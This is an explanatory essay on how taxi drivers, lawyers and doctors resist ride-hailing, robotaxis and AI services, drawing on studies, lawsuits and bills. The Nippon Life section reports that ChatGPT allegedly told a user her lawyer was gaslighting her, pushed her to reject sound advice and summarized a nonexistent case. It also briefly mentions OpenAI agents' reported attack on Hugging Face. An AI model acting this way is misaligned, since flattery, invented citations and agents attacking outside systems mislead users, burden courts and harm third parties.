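Studies disagree on whether ride-hailing saves lives by giving drunk people another way to get home. Early studies compared deaths before and after Uber arrived in each city. Temple University researchers found that UberX, Uber's cheap service, cut drunk-driving deaths by an average of 3.6 percent, an effect that took about nine months to appear (Streetsblog USA, 2015). Uber's luxury service had no such effect, which suggests that price mattered. But a comparison of metropolitan counties found no change in traffic deaths, and Barrios, Hochberg and Yi found an increase of about 3 percent across US cities, possibly because ride-hailing put more cars on the road.

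The most likely reason for the conflict is that Uber's arrival date is a poor measure of how much people used it. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and Davis obtained Uber's monthly trip data for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. Uber's availability explained less than 3 percent of the differences in use between tracts. They too got inconsistent results when they relied on arrival dates. With the trip data, they estimated that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent, as Quartz reported in *Ride sharing reduced US drunk driving deaths by 6%*. The fall was largest on nights and weekends, according to NBER's *Ridesharing’s Effect on Alcohol-Related US Traffic Fatalities* (2021).

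This is the best study of the question, though it depends on data that Uber chose to share, and streets where ride-hailing grew fastest may have changed in other ways. The drop in alcohol-related deaths would also explain only about half of the estimated fall in total deaths, because about a third of US traffic deaths involve alcohol and a 6.1 percent cut in those would lower the total by about 2 percent. Uber has publicised a larger effect, a 23.8 percent drop in crash injuries on Friday and Saturday nights in Houston, but that figure comes from a single city.

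The evidence on assaults is poorer. Uber's safety reports list 12,522 serious sexual assaults in the United States from 2017 to 2022, ranging from unwanted kissing to rape, or about two per million trips. In August 2025 the *New York Times*, citing sealed court records, reported that Uber had received 400,181 complaints of sexual assault or misconduct in the same years, roughly one for every 16,000 trips. Uber said about three-quarters concerned less serious behaviour, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. Nobody has a comparable count for taxis, so it is unclear whether passengers became less safe. An app records who was driving and where the car went, which helps the police after an attack.

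### Opposition to robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its fleet grew from 700 in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. Uber has partly co-opted the technology by offering Waymo rides through its app in some cities. Its drivers cannot do the same, and they now oppose robotaxis much as taxi owners opposed Uber's drivers. Most are defending ordinary wages, because unlike medallion owners they hold no scarce licence and earn little or no rent.

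In Minneapolis, four council members proposed that every robotaxi carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", paid at least the minimum wage and able to steer and brake. This is a review requirement, like the rules that would require a doctor to check an AI system's work. The sponsors cited both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", since the operator would still have to pay a driver. The council passed it, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

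Other attempts to require a human on board have also failed so far. Boston councillors proposed such a rule in 2025 but did not pass it that year. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

Opponents did better where the robotaxi companies were the ones asking for a new law:

- New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal in February 2026 to allow more robotaxis outside New York City.
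- The Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision to legalise robotaxis after meeting labour leaders, including those of the new drivers' union, which represents more than 70,000 people, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. Unions were still rallying against Waymo there in October, as Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, reported from Cambridge.
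- An Illinois bill for a pilot programme had stalled by mid-November, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*.
- A committee of the Washington, D.C., council killed a bill to allow driverless taxis on 12 November, as Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, reported.

In each dispute, the side that needed a new law lost. Waymo also could not easily copy Uber's strategy, because the police can easily spot a driverless car and few people in these places would miss a service they had never had. Spending on lobbying has not made up for these disadvantages. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*), though $12.7 million of it went through an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance.

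The Washington bill failed even though its sponsor had offered drivers substantial concessions. A revised version would have let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively and spent part of the robotaxi fees on retraining them (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Job losses remained a central objection, according to Collins (2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

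The bill would also have nearly recreated the medallion. It allowed each company 200 robotaxis and the whole city 800, so four companies could have filled the quota, and a fifth could then have entered only if the council passed another law. The four would have paid $750 per car for a place in the quota that might have become worth far more.

California will instead fine companies whose robotaxis block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). Because the rule targets a specific harm, companies can comply by improving their cars, which would not have been enough under a rule requiring a person in every car.

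### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's own researchers have published several favourable studies. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund.

Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read 736 reports on driverless and supervised test cars from 2021 to 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. The human benchmark was every police-reported crash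 in the same areas and years, except those on motorways, where driverless Waymos did not yet go.

| Area | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. The human total gives the most weight to the places where people drive most, but weighting it by where Waymo drove instead narrows the overall gap only from 68 to 67 percent.

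Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than the human rate, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's rate would still have been about three-quarters lower.

The study recorded no deaths, but 50 million miles is too short a distance for that to mean much. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a one in three chance of having none.

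The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. It shows whether replacing the average driver with a Waymo would reduce crashes, but a sober, careful driver would set a higher standard, and Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average is too low a standard. Waymos and human drivers may also use different types of road. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage needed to correct for this.

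Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

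*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between a fifth and just over half as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about eight times as likely to be hit from behind as to hit the vehicle in front.

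Jang's results describe the mix of crashes and can't show whether other companies' cars are safer than human drivers. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for that comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Waymo's former rival Cruise that were serious enough to include in their study, but they could not calculate a crash rate for the company. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

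The evidence for Waymo is strong in the places where it has driven, but those places get almost no snow. The unions' claim that robotaxis can't handle severe weather is therefore unresolved for Minneapolis. A council worried mainly about snow could require a monitor for the first winter, then let a company remove the monitor if its cars had driven safely.

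## Lawyers and software that gives legal help

A law licence covers far more than a taxi medallion, which covered one service in one city. Every US state forbids people to practise law without a licence, and many make the unauthorised practice of law a crime. State supreme courts have the final say over who may practise, but they leave much of the enforcement to state bars, which register and discipline lawyers, and to committees made up mostly of lawyers. Attorneys general and prosecutors can also bring cases.

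Some states once placed almost no restriction on who could practise law. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise from 1842, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a court paper that an unlicensed agent had signed for a litigant, because the licensing law protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the end of the nineteenth century companies were competing with lawyers for work outside the courtroom, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services to customers.

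The judges of 1841 described a protective function, but the 1917 ban also protected lawyers' income. Injury to clients seems to have rarely prompted later enforcement. The law professor Deborah Rhode surveyed enforcement authorities for a 1981 study and found that only about 2 percent of their matters came from a customer's complaint and involved a specific injury. That figure may understate the harm, since people who get bad legal advice often never learn that it was bad.

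### Information and advice

Anyone may publish information about the law. The licensing rules apply when someone prepares legal documents for a particular person or gives that person advice, which roughly means applying the law to their situation.

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice. A leaflet that explains how far in advance a landlord must notify a tenant gives information, while a lawyer who reads the notice and tells the tenant that it came too late gives advice. A web form that asks for the date of the notice, counts the days and prints a letter of objection falls in between. Its author wrote the rules for all tenants, but the tenant gets an answer about their own case.

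A tenant can ask a chatbot a general question, paste in a notice and then request a reply to the court, all within a few minutes. To limit the chatbot to legal information rather than advice, its developer would have to make it ignore the facts the tenant had just typed in, which make its answers useful.

### Texas and North Carolina

The first big fight over legal software was about Quicken Family Lawyer, a program on a CD that asked users questions and used their answers to fill in wills, leases and other forms. The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, which the Texas Supreme Court appoints, sued the program's publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge agreed that the program amounted to practising law, since it did more than show people how to complete a blank form, and barred its sale in Texas.

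Within months, the Texas legislature exempted books, forms and software from the definition of practising law if they state clearly that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban.

LegalZoom, which sells wills and company documents online, had a longer dispute with North Carolina's state bar. The bar told it to stop in 2008, and the company sued in 2011. A US Supreme Court decision in a case about teeth whitening improved the company's position in February 2015.

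North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, treated this as an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival. The board argued that it was exempt from federal competition law because it was a state agency. The US Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by people active in the trade is exempt only if state officials actively supervise it.

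Many bar committees resemble the dental board, so the ruling exposed them to similar suits. But a state supreme court counts as the state itself, and a bar that acts under its court's close supervision probably keeps the exemption. LegalZoom sued the North Carolina bar on competition grounds in June 2015, demanding $10.5 million, and they settled that October. LegalZoom agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates and to warn customers that the forms did not replace a lawyer. The bar agreed to support a law allowing such services, and the state passed one in 2016.

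The company could afford this review requirement because a lawyer checked each template once, and thousands of customers could then use it. The Minneapolis proposal for robotaxis, by contrast, would have required a driver in every car. The same agreement would be hard to reach for a chatbot, which writes a new document each time and has no template to check.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay began in 2015 as a free tool for contesting parking tickets and later sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have the software tell a defendant in traffic court what to say through an earpiece. He dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, threatened him with prosecution.

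The FTC acted against DoNotPay in September 2024 for false advertising rather than for practising law. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to judge it. An order that became final in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. A company with a good product could meet that condition by testing it, whereas the bar officials' objection would have applied however well the software performed.

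### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The main test for chatbots is a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March. Its factual claims are so far only allegations.

In 2021, Nippon Life stopped paying Graciela Dela Torre benefits under her employer's disability policy. She sued and settled in January 2024, giving up all claims under the policy in return for a payment, and the judge closed the case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he told her this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion arguing that they had pressed her to sign a blank signature page.

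In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the plaintiff's lawsuit, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason" to do so. By then she had begun a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added the insurer Nippon Life to it. The insurer counts 21 further motions, eight notices and a subpoena in the first case. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited a 2013 decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that Nippon Life's lawyers could not find. When they asked ChatGPT about the nonexistent ruling, it summarized it.

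Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The company accuses OpenAI of causing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have since made a similar accusation about medicine, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.

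Illinois courts define legal practice broadly to include drafting court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. But Nippon Life based its licensing claim against OpenAI on the state's nineteenth-century Attorney Act, which bars unlicensed persons from practising. It did not use the 1917 ban on companies practising law, which Kalish calls the obvious fit. OpenAI could therefore win on the licensing claim without the court deciding whether a company may give legal advice through a chatbot.

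In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reported that the company also said a chatbot isn't a person and that this one has no "legal knowledge or skill". The same motion called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of two conflicting claims. The claims are compatible, since a law book is also useful without having legal knowledge or skill, but a law book, unlike ChatGPT, cannot draft a motion from a reader's own facts.

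The claim about the settlement requires knowledge and intent. Nippon Life answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that the company knew about the settlement through its monitoring of chats. The monitoring argument looks weak, because automated monitoring doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI had read about one woman's settlement. The insurer has also cited OpenAI's report on its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life contrasts with the company's description of ChatGPT as a predictor of words. The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026.

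Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was in the design, and that neither accuracy nor disclaimers would have fixed it. The allegations support this. A real citation would not have saved Dela Torre's motion, because her lawyer was right that the case was closed. She did not want to hear that, and the chatbot encouraged her to reject his advice, although correct but unwelcome advice is a large part of what clients pay lawyers for. Licensing law is an odd remedy for this, though, because it exists mainly to protect clients, and here the client's opponent is seeking damages.

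### New York's chatbot bill

New York legislators proposed a new rule instead of extending an old one. The first version, reproduced on the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), would have prohibited chatbot owners from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. According to Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026), the Senate's version also covered the unauthorised practice of law and would have let people sue. A disclaimer would not have protected the owner.

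Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, said in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that people who pretend to be doctors face criminal charges and that chatbots "hallucinating medical licenses" should meet the same standard. Her argument was about impersonation, but the bill covered any chatbot that gave professional advice, even one that never claimed to have a licence. It also relied on the old distinction between information and advice without clarifying it, so owners would have had to guess which answers counted as advice. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) made both objections. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reported that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, predicted frivolous lawsuits.

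The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI, speaking for itself and not the whole association, supported the bill in January 2026. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee complained that the bill covered too many professions, including surveying and interior design, and asked legislators to begin where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. Its specific edits dealt with definitions and the size of the warning text, and none would have limited the ban to chatbots that pose as professionals.

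A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February, but the sponsors narrowed it in the spring. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Only the attorney general could enforce this, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and operators would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed their safeguards. This version would probably not have covered Dela Torre's conversations, since Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer.

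The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) showed no floor vote in either house by early September.

### People who sue without a lawyer

The strongest argument for letting chatbots give legal advice is that many people have no other source of it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems.

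More people are now going to federal court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For years, people representing themselves accounted for about 11 percent of the cases. In the 2025 fiscal year, their share was 16.8 percent, and their 41,490 cases were nearly double the earlier average, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a similar rise, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent, in about 2.8 million filings.

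Both studies also looked for AI-written text. Kalish puts the share at over 18 percent of pro se filings in each, but their main figures are slightly lower. In a sample of 1,600 filings, Shah and Levy's test flagged 0.1 percent of those from 2019 to 2022, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Cohen-Sasson gives 13.9 percent for complaints filed since chatbots became common. This is a net figure, measured against earlier complaints, and it excludes people who used a standard court form.

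Shah and Levy's AI detector flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the increase. The detector is more likely to miss AI text that people have reworded.

It is less certain that AI caused the surge in lawsuits. If the share of people without lawyers had stayed at 11 percent, they would have filed over a third fewer cases in 2025. Only about a tenth of that year's sampled filings contained detectable AI text, so detectable AI drafting would explain little more than a quarter of the extra cases. Others may have written their own complaints after chatbots encouraged them to sue. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study doesn't establish whether AI brought in new litigants or persuaded people to drop their lawyers. It also objects to describing people as a burden for using the only help they can afford.

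Results have hardly changed. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives these figures from Shah and Levy for people representing themselves:

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | About 20% | About 23% |
| Litigant won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The number of cases has nearly doubled, so although the percentages are similar, many more people get each outcome. Of every 100 cases before AI, about 20 were settled and 60 dismissed. If there are now almost 200, about 45 will be settled and roughly 120 dismissed. More people are getting something from the courts, though some defendants may settle only because it costs less than fighting the case. Twice as many defendants are also paying lawyers to fight claims that judges dismiss. Cases take about as long as before, so the federal courts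 seem to have handled the extra work so far.

In Cohen-Sasson's data, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of complaints with signs of AI and 53.6 percent of the others. This difference doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak claims, whom lawyers had turned away, may be more likely to use a chatbot.

Both studies also leave out state courts, where most poor people encounter the legal system. These courts handle evictions, debt claims and divorces, and in eviction and debt cases the person without a lawyer is usually the defendant. A chatbot that gets a tenant to file an answer on time might prevent an automatic loss, but the federal figures would not show it.

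Invented citations create work for an opponent or a judge's clerk, who has to search for each one before concluding that it doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected more than a thousand court decisions worldwide about AI-invented material. People without lawyers account for somewhat more than half, and lawyers for most of the rest. Software could catch many of these errors by checking each citation against a database of published decisions before showing the draft to the user, and legislators could require that check without banning software from giving legal advice.

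### Utah and Arizona

Two states have allowed new kinds of legal providers and counted the complaints. In one of them, Utah, the supreme court opened a "sandbox" in 2020, a supervised trial in which companies could apply to offer legal services through nonlawyers or software. The court's innovation office watched for three kinds of harm to clients: getting a wrong legal result, failing to use a right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need. Participants had to report the complaints they received regularly, and the office recorded fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services.

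Arizona has let people who are not lawyers own law firms since 2021. By 2025 it had licensed more than 100 such firms, including one owned by the accounting company KPMG. Stanford researchers who studied Arizona and Utah in 2022 found no sign of substantial harm to consumers.

These results count against the claim that clients are safe only with traditional law firms, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots, because lawyers still do most of the legal work in Arizona's new firms and few of Utah's participants gave advice through software alone. Complaints are also a poor measure of legal quality. Dela Torre, for example, seems to have been satisfied with ChatGPT and kept describing it to the court as a tool for people like her.

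Utah has since tightened its entry rules to favour services for people who lack legal help. Its programme shrank from 39 participants in 2022 to about a dozen, while Arizona's kept growing.

### Lawyers' own use of AI

The bars are more permissive about AI when a lawyer uses it. The committee that backed New York's chatbot bill also wrote the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's governing body approved on 31 October. The 96-page guidelines cover checking AI-assisted work, confidentiality, fees and AI agents. The American Bar Association issued similar guidance in 2024, and California has proposed changes to its rules.

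Under this approach, lawyers may use AI but remain responsible for the result. In *Not Ready For Prime Time* (Techdirt, 2026), the lawyer Cathy Gellis argues that the tools are still too unreliable, and protect private data too poorly, for lawyers to assume that using them is ethical. She is also alarmed that many companies' legal departments now hire only firms that use AI.

The first version of a New York bill would have let a law firm draft a tenant's defence with a chatbot and charge for checking it, but would have exposed the chatbot's owner to a lawsuit for giving the same draft directly to the tenant. This difference in treatment has a reasonable basis, because a lawyer can recognise a bad argument and a client can complain to the bar about a careless lawyer. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented.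 But judges can also penalise people who represent themselves, and lawyers had a financial interest in the bill that they don't have in rules for their own conduct.

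## Doctors and AI that works without them

Much like the bar associations, US radiologists accepted AI that helps a professional and opposed AI that replaces one. In June 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America commented to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical software may go on sale. They backed programs that assist radiologists and opposed programs that interpret scans without a physician's confirmation, even ones that only pick out normal scans. According to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that nobody had good criteria for judging whether such a program would work equally well at different hospitals.

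The line also matched how radiologists earn money. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays a radiologist for interpreting a scan and writing a report. A radiologist who uses software to measure a tumour finishes sooner and still collects the fee, but loses it if software clears a normal scan without a radiologist's report. Radiology Business quotes the letter's suggestion for a first autonomous use, software that incidentally detects undiagnosed chronic disease. That would have sent doctors more patients without taking any reports away from radiologists.

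### The provider-gain model

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) presents an economic model of this pattern. The doctors in the model gain from AI at first and lose from it later, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's rulers stand to lose from a new technology as soon as it arrives.

The model calls each paid interpretation and report a review. Doctors' gain from using AI in one case is

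s(q) = B(q) − θx(q).

The AI's capability, measured against the difficulty of a typical report, is q. B(q) is the money doctors save because AI does part of their work, such as preparing images. x(q) is the number of paid reviews per case that AI makes unnecessary, and θ is the profit on each review (the fee minus the value of the doctor's time). Doctors support AI while s is positive and oppose it once s is negative.

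In the paper's main example, the difficulty of reports follows a bell curve, and q is measured in standard deviations from the average. AI can assist with a report once q reaches that report's difficulty. It can replace the doctor only once q exceeds that difficulty by δ, because no doctor would be there to catch its errors. The example sets δ = 1. Assistance eventually saves b = 1/4 of the fee per case, autonomy eventually removes e = 1 review per case, and θ is 1/2 of the fee. The table applies the formulas to a fee of $100.

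| Capability (q) | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can do alone | Savings kept | Profit lost | Doctors' gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $10.59 | $5.82 | $4.77 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | $25.00 | $50.00 | −$25.00 |

Doctors gain most when q is about −0.19. Beyond that point, they lose more in reviews than they save with each improvement, but they are still better off than without AI until q reaches about 0.69. A profession could therefore welcome AI for years and then fight a better version of the same product. It would never turn against the AI if the eventual savings, b, exceeded the eventual loss, θe. Opposition is likely in screening, where most scans are normal, because AI that assists doctors shortens those reports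 a little, while autonomous AI removes them from doctors' work.

### Too little AI and too many reviews

The model then adds a policymaker, such as Medicare or a private insurer, who decides what share of cases to switch to AI. Doctors influence this choice through lobbying, public statements and seats on advisory committees. In the example, a dollar of benefit to patients counts three-quarters as much as a dollar for doctors (λ = 0.75).

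Suppose an independent body sets the number of AI-read scans that a doctor must also review at the level best for patients. The policymaker then controls only how widely to use AI, and stops expanding it when the next case would be worth −s(q)/λ to patients. At q = 2, that value is about $23.50, and patients get AI in 40 percent of cases, though 52 percent would be best for them. This forgone value rises towards $33 as AI improves, because doctors' losses keep growing. Between q = 0.24 and q = 2.74, the use of AI falls as the AI gets better.

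If the policymaker also sets the review requirement, doctors can get it to require reviews that patients would not choose to pay for. At q = 2, patients would want a doctor to review about 16 of every 100 scans that AI has read, but the policymaker requires about 33. The extra fees soften doctors' opposition, so the use of AI rises to 43 percent of cases. Patients still lose more than twice as much overall as when the independent body sets the number of reviews.

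### Assumptions and rival explanations

Fooken and colleagues analyse no new data, so these amounts only illustrate the argument. They assume that fees stay fixed as AI improves, that everyone knows how good the AI is and that doctors earn a profit on each review. But a doctor paid a fixed amount per case gains nothing from an extra review and has to spend time on it, so the model predicts that these doctors would press for too few reviews.

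It also assumes that the organised doctors own the AI service and keep its savings even after it replaces their reports, but often a hospital or a software company would keep them. If the doctors receive nothing from cases that AI handles alone, their opposition starts at q = 0.07 instead of 0.69. Letting one policymaker set both rules can then leave patients better off than separating the decisions, though in the example this happens only for very capable AI, with q between about 2.85 and 4.12. It further assumes that doctors gain the same amount from every adopted case. If AI spread quickly into harder cases, where it still needed a doctor, the gap between what patients want and what they get could shrink.

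Earlier research supports parts of the model. Fooken and colleagues cite studies showing that physicians' political spending influences state laws on what nurses may do, and that specialties with closer ties to Medicare's fee-advisory committee get higher prices. They also point to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies found that it did not make diagnoses more accurate. This resembles the early stage of the model, in which doctors push for more use of an assistive tool than its value to patients justifies.

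Fooken and colleagues accept that resistance would also have other causes. AI may perform unpredictably or differently from site to site, as the radiologists argued in 2020. Doctors may struggle to combine their own judgement with a program's. Liability law may favour a doctor who follows standard practice over one who follows an AI recommendation. In the model, the number of reviews that is best for patients already includes those justified by reasonable caution about performance, and lobbying adds more. Nobody can observe that best number directly, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether a review requirement comes from caution or self-interest.

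Liability does not explain the radiologists' position very well, because they supported AI assistants even though an assistant can expose them to more blame. Brown University researchers asked 652 adults to judge a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), 56.3 percent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9 percent did when an AI program had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the program's flags were false alarms.

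The best test of the model would compare doctors who are paid in different ways. Hospital doctors in Denmark earn salaries, and researchers there have used past chest X-rays to study whether AI could report the normal ones on its own. A program tested in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients could have handled about 8 percent of all the X-rays while catching 99 percent of the abnormal ones. If the model is right, opposition to such software should be weaker in Denmark than in the United States, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

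### Eye screening and AI therapy

Medicare already pays for one examination that AI completes without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness, and reports the result in an ordinary clinic. Eye doctors had little to lose from it. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so the system mostly reaches patients whom eye doctors would not have examined anyway. In the model's terms, x is small. The system also refers patients with signs of disease to specialists, which may add to eye doctors' income.

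Therapy is different because an AI therapist replaces the session that a human therapist charges for. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect immediately. It bans offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it treat clients directly, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling and peer support.

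These rules allow the savings and protect therapists' sessions, as the model would predict. They would also make sense to a legislator worried by reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves. But a company cannot earn permission by showing in a trial that its program helps people, which seems to protect therapists more than clients. The law may also miss much of the risk, since people can confide in a general chatbot that isn't sold as therapy.

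Pennsylvania has gone to court over chatbots presented as psychiatrists. The case focuses on false credentials, a narrower target similar to the one in the final version of New York's chatbot bill. A rule against false credentials leaves room for a program that identifies itself as AI.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI that state law would otherwise forbid. In January 2026 it began a 12-month trial of AI prescription renewals with the company Doctronic. A patient in Utah chooses a medicine from a list of about 190, answers questions and pays $4. The AI confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled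 drugs.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician checks each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. Deseret News (2026) reported that the company needs 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes to leave the first phase.

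The state's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that a refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions with other drugs. The state refused the next day, because physicians were still approving every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board could not stop the trial because the legislature had given a different office the right to waive the rules.

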